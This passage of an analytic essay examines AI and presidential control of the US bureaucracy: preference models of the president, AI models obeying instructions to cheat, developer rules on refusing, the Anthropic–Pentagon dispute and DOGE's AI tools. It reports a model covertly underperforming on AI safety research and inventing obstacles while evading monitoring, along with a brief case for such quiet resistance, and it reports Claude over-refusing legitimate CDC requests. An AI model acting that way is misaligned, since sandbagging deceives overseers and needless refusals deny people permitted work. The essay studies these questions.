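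*Slaughter* may weaken the remaining protections. Sotomayor noted that older precedents still allow Congress to protect lower officials, but that the majority's chain of dependence extends to the lowest ranks. She added that the government's lawyer did not deny this implication. Her list of agencies likely to lose their independence includes the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. If it does, civil servants could keep their right of appeal, but the president could fire the people who decide their cases.

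### A model of the president

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), law professor and former Justice Department attorney Alan Rozenshtein argued that presidents' main problem was never a lack of legal control. His lecture drew on research with his colleague Nicholas Bednar. A president has nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. Career staff may resist an instruction, but often they don't know what the president wants. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders and nothing would happen.

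Rozenshtein's account of how a president could gain real control of the bureaucracy begins with monitoring. In 2025 DOGE used an AI model to sort employees' replies to a mass email. He argues that if software can judge whether an employee's work is essential, it can also judge whether her messages sound disloyal. The government runs its own email systems, and its employees have little legal privacy in them.

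The White House would then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Rozenshtein calls this model "TrumpGPT". Agencies would use it to check whether memos, meeting agendas and recommendations fit the president's priorities. In a stricter version, which he described to the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, officials would have to clear a policy with this "oracle" before adopting it.

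In the next step, the model goes beyond checking officials' work against what the president has said and produces views on matters he has never thought about. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious president can attend to only 20 or 30 issues and leaves the rest to others. The model could compare a rule on wetland permits with the president's energy policy, or guidance on organic food labels with his farm policy, and return an answer in his name. White House staff would regularly show him a sample of these answers and correct the model where he disagreed.

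Rozenshtein offers this as a challenge to the theory's supporters. If the president should control the executive because the whole nation elected him, then having a machine apply his preferences to millions of decisions should be the most democratic way to govern. Rozenshtein considers this conclusion absurd and thinks it counts against the theory. A supporter could fairly answer that the theory requires a president to be responsible for decisions, and that a guess about what he would have said is not his decision.

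The scheme would be easiest to build for individual cases, such as benefit claims, immigration applications and import charges. Rozenshtein estimates that these make up about 99% of what the executive does by volume. He told Goldsmith that it would not be hard to put every asylum application through a scoring model and tune it towards refusing everyone or towards generosity. Yet even Taft's opinion in *Myers*, on which Roberts relied, accepted that there may be cases, decided by an official after a hearing, in which the president can't properly dictate the result, though he may dismiss the official afterwards. In *Presidential Administration After Arthrex*, Rosenblum and Hills (2026) want to build on the distinction in *Myers* between politics, which a president may control, and administration, where the law may limit him to supervision. A scoring model would complicate any such rule, because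 the president could use it to influence every case without intervening in any particular one.

### Information going up

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) replied that the larger change would come from sending information up to the president. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, imagines a single system in the Oval Office. The president would send questions to a central program, which would pass them to separate AI agents, each with access to its own classified and unclassified data. There might be one agent per department, or one each for briefings, legal analysis and finding flaws in a plan. DiNapoli suggests that such a system could have improved intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and could also have advised President John F. Kennedy directly.

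DiNapoli thinks that presidents will adopt such a system because company executives and presidents' own subordinates already use AI to help with decisions. Few rules would stop them. Most limits on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president can legally disregard. The Constitution's limits on searches and the law on keeping presidential records would still apply. Congress could refuse to fund the system unless it kept logs of the president's questions and its answers. Some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill, belong to the president alone, and DiNapoli asks whether a president who simply followed the model's advice would still be making them.

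Weber argued that rulers depend on their officials for information. DiNapoli's proposal would reduce that dependence by letting a president query every agency's files, but by less than it might appear, because officials write most of those files and may write less down once they know the White House can search everything. DiNapoli himself worries that a model inclined to flatter its user would create an echo chamber at the top of the government.

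The two designs would also work well together, and could give a president both of the things Truman complained of lacking. An agency could use a preference model to learn what the president wants, and the president could use a system that reads the agency's files to see whether it complied.

### Would it track the president?

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on whether a president's preferences are stable enough to copy. His example was a second US strike on a suspected drug-smuggling boat in September 2025. Trump had said he would not have wanted it, but Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would certainly have ordered it as long as it brought no bad publicity. A model trained on the president's statements would have advised against the strike, while one trained on his general conduct might have advised in favour, and it still isn't clear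 which would have been the faithful copy.

Rozenshtein answers that the model only has to represent the president better than officials do now. He concedes that it would add little to prominent decisions, because the president's close advisers already work hard at guessing what he wants. It would add most in obscure parts of the government that nobody from the White House is watching.

A model that predicts the president's preferences has the least to learn from on obscure matters, because the president has said the least about them and may not have a preference at all. If a president has never thought about organic food labels, the answer comes from the model and from whoever chose its training material and wrote its instructions. Control would pass to a few White House staff, much as discretion over Dutch student grants passed to the people who designed the software.

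Having the president review a sample of the model's decisions would catch some errors, but probably not the rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes a million decisions a year and the president reviews a random 20 each week, or about 1,000 a year. If the model consistently gets one type of case wrong, and that type makes up one decision in 2,000, it makes 500 such mistakes a year, and there is about a 61% chance that the president sees none of them. Staff could do better by deliberately looking at unusual cases, but they would need to know which cases were unusual, and the people who know that are mostly the officials the model is supposed to overrule.

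Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation, since agencies raise facts the president did not know. Rozenshtein considered it an open question whether human deliberation would still be needed. Goldsmith proposed instead training several models at lower levels on the judgment of people the president trusts, such as a defence secretary chosen for expertise. Both agreed that this would strengthen the president's control further. It also seems the more realistic design, because a specialist has views on many more of the relevant questions than the president does.

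A president could benefit even from a model that reflects his wishes poorly, because he could take credit for its popular decisions and call the others software errors. Voters would then not know whom to blame, contrary to the theory. Charles Pinckney raised a similar concern at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, when he warned that a president with a weak council would hide behind its approval.

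By the end of the conversation, Rozenshtein was defending the smaller claim that even a 10% increase in a president's power would matter a great deal. An increase of that size does not require AI that can infer the president's wishes. When the president has given a clear written order, software only has to find the documents that conflict with it, as tools at the Administration for Children and Families already do with job descriptions and grants.

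### What AI can do in an office now

Governments have so far given AI less authority than their announcements suggest. In January 2025 the emirate of Abu Dhabi said it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) by 2027 to automate all its government processes and introduce more than 200 AI systems. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree left the prime minister responsible for the system.

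The US government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, said in August 2025 that AI was "100%" how the administration planned to make up for the staff it had lost, according to a tracker kept by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. But by April 2026 only about half of the AI uses in the federal inventory were deployed or in pilot, according to figures reported by the Washington Examiner. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the best AI systems had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, perhaps because of limits in the technology or bureaucratic inertia. Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build anything like the oracle within three to five years, and Rozenshtein largely agreed about the full version.

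The technology is a smaller obstacle now than when they spoke in December 2025. Rozenshtein said then that AI agents could plan over five to fifteen minutes, but directing the bureaucracy would take agents that could plan over weeks or months and deal with thousands of people. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, but an agent that can finish a long task may still give bad advice.

Part of a policy official's job is to notice what matters, and a briefing that misses the main point is worse than a slow one. A president who replaced his policy staff with AI might therefore end up worse informed. Screening other people's memos and scoring applications against fixed criteria require much less of this judgment.

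Even screening would produce many false alarms. If an agency writes 10,000 memos and 1% of them conflict with the president's orders, a tool that catches 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other memos will flag 90 correctly and 495 by mistake. People would have to read all 585 to find the real conflicts. A White House that mainly wanted officials to be cautious might not mind the mistakes, because officials who had seen colleagues wrongly flagged would start to leave out anything that might be flagged, including advice that an order was unlawful.

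## Could the AI system or its maker refuse instead?

The calculation with fifty officials assumed that an AI model would refuse an order as often as one person would. When researchers have compared the two directly, the models refused much less often.

### Instructions to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them. Higher reports earned more money, so some writers asked for lies. The researchers gave the instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, who stood to lose money if they disobeyed. Nearly all the people and models obeyed instructions to be honest. When the writer wanted the maximum reported every time, about half of the people refused. In a test of four models, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of such instructions, and the other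 three (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed 98%.

In a second experiment, the agents declared someone's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed less often than in the first, possibly because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting dice. Across both experiments, people carried out about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60 to 95%.

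These numbers are more reliable evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size. The human agents were online volunteers playing for small sums, and a clerk who could lose a salary might obey more often. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models.

Warnings helped, but the most effective one was very narrow. After a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, three of the four models still usually cheated at dice. To change that, the researchers had to end the user's instruction with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. In a ministry, the people who would write such a ban work for the minister, so a refusal that the minister can't remove has to come from the developer's training.

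Some of the cheating happened without any improper instruction. In an earlier experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 95% of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. Others set a dial for a simple program, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. A minister could likewise tell an AI system to cut the cost of a benefit as far as possible, and leave it to find the claimants who are easiest to cut off, without giving an unlawful order that someone could refuse.

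### What developers tell their models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, addressed this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure of power, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

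To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or secret. The constitution absolutely forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It leaves lesser cases to Claude's judgment, probably including that of the minister who stops payments to a disliked group. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, which matters because governments are among the customers for specialised models.

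OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the rules now rest on faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, and four other values: harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of that, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. A model would presumably start out in favour of following a minister's order, and would have to decide whether the harm outweighed the instruction.

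### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for a narrower test, under which AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their users only within the law and should refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and his co-authors think it is no longer necessary to translate a few statutes into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined doing, because current models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents.

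Training a model to obey the law is easier to defend than asking it to judge legitimacy. It holds the AI to the duty officials already have, and it doesn't impose the company's politics on anyone. The hardest problem is who decides what the law requires.

If the executive branch decides what the law allows, an AI's refusal to break the law may fail as a check when it is most needed. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could waterboard prisoners. Jack Goldsmith, who then ran the office, withdrew that opinion in 2004. An AI that relied on the office's reading of the law would have accepted its definition for nearly two years.

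The model could instead predict how a court would rule, but courts can overrule their own precedents. If someone had asked a law-following AI in March 2025 to draft Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal, it should have refused, under a precedent that the Supreme Court overruled fifteen months later.

A sensible compromise is for the AI to refuse only clearly illegal orders, and to send doubtful ones to a human lawyer and keep a record. It would then refuse to shoot peaceful protesters or falsify an election count. This would do much less to prevent executive aggrandizement. A law-following AI would have sent Hungary's judges their retirement letters, because parliament had passed the law. Under Anthropic's broader test, the AI might have refused, but then a model trained by a private company would have overruled an elected parliament.

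### A model that did worse work without saying so

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra covertly resisted some AI safety research by abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. After seeing this, OpenAI staff gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it.

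Officials have long resisted in this way, and there is a case for it. A manager can replace or retrain a model that refuses openly, so quiet resistance might be the only kind that lasts. But the model's doubts may be mistaken, and every copy may share them. The agency can't tell a principled objection from incompetence, and a claimant whose file is handled carelessly has no record of a refusal to show a judge. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude to decline openly rather than secretly hand over weaker work. That seems like the right rule for an AI official, even though it makes the AI easier to replace.

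### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also refuse through its usage policy, which limits what customers may do with its models. The clearest test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

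US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, under a usage policy that allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

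Anthropic had little power to enforce these limits. On the commercial version of Claude, it runs software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't read the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. If the department had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Unlike an official, who can refuse a particular order when she reads it, Anthropic could only refuse whole categories of use in advance.

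On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

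The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March the Defense Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

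The department did have grievances. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a restriction only if the department called the company for permission in real time, which would be a serious problem in combat. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but the refusals show that a model trained to refuse may also obstruct a public health agency doing its job.

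### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. A 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and refers to sabotage by any person. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

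On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on the 2010 law and on the orders by Trump and Hegseth. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk and that nothing in the law let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with the company. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had backed away from the memo's central claim that Anthropic might have backdoor access to deployed models. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin stressed that the department could choose another vendor.

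On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation.

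The case depended largely on whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to include skilfully controlling something and "deny" to include declining to allow it, so it could judge Anthropic by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had been concerned with subversion through deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

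Henderson's reading seems closer to what most people understand by a supply chain risk, since the same definition lists sabotage and malicious functions. But the majority also had a practical worry. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's later finding about GPT-6 Astra gives that worry some support, though it concerned a rival's model and nobody at OpenAI had intended the behaviour. The finding also suggests the department would face much the same uncertainty with another vendor.

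The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, while Lin found that the department punished the company for public criticism. The refusal explains why the department wanted to stop using Claude better than it explains why Hegseth told contractors to cut every tie with the company, even for work unrelated to the military. Lawfare, a legal publication, had similarly accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

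Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, but the exclusion under the 2018 law still barred the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

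### Who should set the limits?

If AI does the work of officials who might have refused an order, the companies that build it may be the last ones outside the government able to refuse before the order takes effect. They know what their models do badly, and a large company can afford lawyers that a dismissed clerk can't. Anthropic's refusal also showed the public that the US government was demanding AI contracts with no limits beyond the law, which few Americans would have known without the dispute.

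But voters did not elect Amodei, and they have no way to remove his company. Trump and Hegseth both objected that a private company was trying to dictate to the military, and that objection has force whether or not they responded lawfully. A company that can refuse a president it distrusts can also refuse one it merely dislikes, or do favours for one it supports.

The veto was also weaker than Hegseth suggested. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, though Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo. MeriTalk reported that by June the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was putting OpenAI and Google models on its classified networks with little disruption. Even if every major vendor refused, an agency could download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and retrain it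 to stop refusing.

Refusing also threatened Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and it feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full measures stood. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Given these risks, a smaller company might reasonably decide never to object.

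The administration has tried to settle the question through standard contract terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which it buys AI. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause. On paper such a clause offers substantial protection, because it gives the government no right to use a model unlawfully. But when the vendor can't see the prompts, the agency's own lawyers decide what is lawful, much as the Office of Legal Counsel did in 2002. The clause also allows any use that falls into a gap in the law, and Amodei objected that the law on surveillance has such gaps.

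Congress could require a human decision before a weapon kills, or a warrant before an agency uses AI to assemble a profile of an American from purchased data. Legislation would be a better source of limits than a company's usage policy because it would apply to every vendor and to models the government runs itself, and because the legislators who wrote it would have to face voters. But it would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

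## What did DOGE do with AI in 2025?

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the civil service and tried to automate parts of its work, largely through DOGE. The staff cuts were large and well documented, but the automation was much smaller and the public knows less about it.

### From the January order to July 2026

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order renamed an existing technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service, and set up a temporary organization inside it that would end on 4 July 2026. It also required agency heads to form DOGE teams and give the service full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. The billionaire Elon Musk led the effort. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026), Musk's associates arrived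 at agencies with little or no warning and overruled career staff and even Trump's own officials.

On 28 January the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sent federal employees an email known as "Fork in the Road". It offered those who agreed to leave by the end of September paid leave until then. On 22 February OPM emailed again, asking everyone for about five bullet points on what they had done that week. Musk wrote on his social media site, X, that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation, though the Economic Policy Institute notes that the email itself did not say this. OPM soon began asking for the bullet points every week, but some agencies told staff not to reply. OPM dropped the exercise in August, according to FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets ‘five bullets’ emails for federal workers*.

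By then Musk had fallen out with Trump and left. In November 2025 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE no longer existed and that his office had absorbed most of its functions, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025). But in July 2026 nearly two dozen employees whom DOGE had hired or vetted still worked in the government, including the Pentagon's chief data officer.

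### Who left

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that the combined workforce of 22 large agencies fell by nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3%, between December 2024 and January 2026. About 378,000 employees left and the agencies hired 127,000. Of those who left, about 129,000 had taken a deferred resignation offer, and only 6,331, fewer than 2%, lost their jobs in formal layoffs. Many of the rest retired or resigned in the usual way, as a good number would have in any year.

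Courts and Congress mostly acted against layoffs and firings. District judges paused mass layoffs and the firing of recently hired staff, but higher courts lifted those orders. In November 2025 Congress cancelled the layoffs that had begun since 1 October and barred new ones until the end of January. These measures did little about the resignation offer, because employees who agree to leave have no dismissal to challenge.

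Staff losses also varied widely by agency. The Education Department shrank by 46%, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) went from 4,895 employees to 258. Homeland Security lost only 1%, partly because the hiring freeze exempted immigration enforcement.

### Sorting contracts at Veterans Affairs

The DOGE tool with the fullest public record picked out contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and the programmer, Sahil Lavingia, published a version of the code with Musk's approval.

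In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA counted 76,000 of them, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day. Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, started on 17 March. He used AI to help write the code and finished a first version of the tool on his second day.

The script gave an AI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, which usually contain only summary information. In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In a second pass over the same text, it labelled the contract either "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it, or not munchable. Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to cut diversity programmes and services that VA staff could easily provide themselves.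 ProPublica went through the prompt and showed that he did not define core medical work, a "necessary consultant" or a diversity programme. He also did not explain how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires.

In its first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes used an unrelated number from the page, although the correct values were already in a public database.

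The second pass flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including several for internet service. One was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model found none of the details it was meant to look for in that contract, treated the work as administrative, and labelled it "munchable". It flagged more than 500 others because they matched a list of tasks that the VA could supposedly bring in-house, although a hiring freeze prevented the VA from taking on staff to do them.

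Haste explains many of these errors, but the prompt was also biased towards cancelling contracts. ProPublica found that when Lavingia added to the prompt in response to earlier mistakes, he only addressed contracts the model had failed to flag. He thought he had probably added one passage because a DOGE colleague told him a previous version wasn't aggressive enough.

Lavingia then passed the list to VA employees. He says they corrected the dollar values and that the department cancelled nothing without human review. The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts by the time ProPublica published its findings in June 2025. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments.

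Two dozen is only about 1% of the contracts the tool flagged and 4% of those the VA cancelled. The overlap could be larger, because the department refused to give details to Congress or reporters. But a contract's place on the list doesn't prove that the tool caused its cancellation. DOGE had been choosing VA contracts to cut before Lavingia arrived. VA staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, in no more than 255 characters, and many employees could not find out who made the final decisions. The review seems to have stopped or at least delayed most of the tool's suggestions, but nobody outside the VA can tell how carefully staff considered the rest.

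### Other tools, running and planned

A few other uses of AI went beyond planning. DOGE staff at OPM used Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, to classify replies to the "Fork in the Road" email, according to a Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. Kupor told FedScoop that OPM had also used AI on the weekly bullet points, but probably not for any deep analysis. Alper's *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email* reports that he called the processing "very manual" and "not efficient". Tech Policy Press noted that the Army confirmed using a tool called CamoGPT, which reportedly searched Army records for references to diversity programmes.

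DOGE also sped up the release of GSAi, a chatbot at the General Services Administration (GSA). Fortune (2025) reported that about 1,500 employees had it by March 2025 for general tasks such as drafting emails. DOGE hoped to use it later to analyse contracts.

The more ambitious projects seem to have remained plans or trials. An early DOGE recruiter looked for engineers to build AI agents that would replace tens of thousands of government positions, according to beSpacific's *DOGE Is in Its AI Era*. DOGE officials proposed using AI to help consolidate the VA's benefits claims department. ITC.ua lists AutoRIF, software that could assist with mass layoffs, among DOGE's experiments. Reports that DOGE used AI to look for disloyal messages at the Environmental Protection Agency rely on unnamed sources.

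### What the auditors found

DOGE's access to government systems worried many people more than its chatbots did. In April 2026, GAO published two audits of that access under the same main title. The first, *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), examined the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, including benefits, salaries and tax refunds.

Two DOGE employees had access to the bureau's systems in early 2025. One could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show him data. He had no account of his own, so the logs don't record what he saw. The other could view and copy data in three systems. The bureau also mistakenly gave his account permission to change payment data in one of them for about a day, after confusion over a request that had been amended several times. He received his login only after the bureau corrected the mistake, and GAO found no evidence that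 he altered anything. These findings on access are preliminary, and GAO plans a second report.

The bureau had fully carried out only five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked. The second employee never signed the rules for using its systems or completed the required training. On 30 January he emailed two DOGE staff at GSA a file listing USAID payments to more than 350 named people. He had no approval to share the file, and he put its password in the same email. The bureau discovered this only when it examined his laptop after he resigned on 6 February. Two days later a court order shut DOGE out of the payment systems until April.

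One of the team's projects was to identify foreign aid payments that might conflict with a new order from Trump. The team didn't need AI for this. Most agencies pay their bills through this one bureau, so a few people there could find payments they would otherwise have had to ask each agency about.

The other audit, of the National Labor Relations Board, began after a whistleblower, an IT employee, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE staff had unlawfully entered the board's case systems in March and might have let foreign actors steal data. GAO looked only at the period from 16 April to 25 July, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. Two DOGE employees had requested access to all seven of the board's human resources systems, and the board created accounts for them on two of the systems. The employees never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins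 during the period it examined. Because the audit didn't cover March, it doesn't show whether the whistleblower's allegation is true.

### Coup, carelessness or modernisation?

The most alarming reading came early, on 9 February 2025, when Salvaggio (2025) argued in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* that DOGE was using AI to take decisions away from Congress and the civil service. In his view, leaders would only have to treat AI as a plausible replacement for officials long enough to get rid of them, even if it did not work well. The officials' knowledge would leave with them, and whoever wrote a chatbot's instructions could redirect the agency, as Schneier and Sanders also feared. If the system failed, the government would depend on the companies that built it for repairs.

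Some of Salvaggio's argument fits what happened. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran technology services at GSA, told his staff that a smaller government would be a "huge opportunity" for automation. At the VA, one engineer reduced judgments about what veterans' hospitals need to a few lines of instructions. But the later steps in the argument did not happen. A quarter of a million jobs disappeared, and no AI system took over the work on a comparable scale. The Social Security Administration instead reorganised its remaining staff to fill front-line gaps. By mid-2026 the administration had reversed some cuts, and agencies were planning to hire again.

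His claim that AI served as an excuse is harder to test, since nobody knows how many people the administration would have let go without the promise of automation. The resignation offer is some evidence against his claim, because OPM made the offer across the government without checking whose work software could do.

Critics such as POGO, a watchdog group, saw something less organised, with hasty cuts and unreliable claims of savings. In The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, the law professor Michael Karanicolas warned that agencies were losing the experts they would need to judge whether the new AI tools worked. Auditors' findings support the critics' doubts about the savings. In July 2026 DOGE's website still claimed $110 billion in savings from contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of these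 savings were wrong or lacked evidence. DOGE had counted $1.7 billion for a military health contract that nobody had cancelled or reduced. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

USAID almost vanished while Homeland Security kept its staff. These outcomes followed the president's priorities, so carelessness alone can't explain them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* argues that the administration made the cuts without going through Congress. That is a more convincing case for a power grab than Salvaggio's, and it doesn't depend on AI.

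DOGE did take on real problems. The government kept federal retirement records on paper in a Pennsylvania mine, and earlier administrations had failed to fully digitise the process. At the end of June 2026 OPM announced that it would stop sending paper there, because DOGE engineers had built a website to replace the forms. The VA receives more than two million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one, so it had good reason to look for faster methods. In Axios' *Trump's OPM director* (2025), Kupor said that turning around such an organisation needed someone with Musk's personality, though he thought Musk could have used different tactics. But the retirement project was ordinary software and did not require mass departures or access to the Treasury's payment data.

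### How much did the AI matter?

Without AI, the administration could still have made the resignation offer, dismantled USAID and put its people inside the Treasury. It would probably have cancelled many of the same VA contracts too, since DOGE was already choosing contracts to cancel by other means. Presidential orders, access to systems and officials' willingness to comply mattered far more than AI. DOGE is therefore weak evidence that AI has already shifted power towards the president, though it suggests what a president's team would like AI to do.

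Some of the VA tool's faults were easy to fix even then. Lavingia used an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it, although newer ones could take in more than 50 times as much text. A better model would have read the whole of each contract it reviewed and got the value right. It would still have had to guess what counted as a necessary consultant, and it might have more consistently applied an instruction that favoured cancellation.

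The tool's main safeguard was the VA's staff, who, according to Lavingia, corrected its figures and decided what to cancel. At the same time, the administration was aiming to cut about 80,000 of the department's jobs. By January 2026, the VA had about 35,000 fewer employees than at the end of 2024.

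## What happens when government databases are joined and matched against voter rolls?

The order that created DOGE also directed it to help agencies' computer systems exchange data, according to GAO's *DOGE Data Protection* (2026). American law had made such exchanges difficult for half a century, and most of that difficulty was intentional.

### Why agencies kept their records apart

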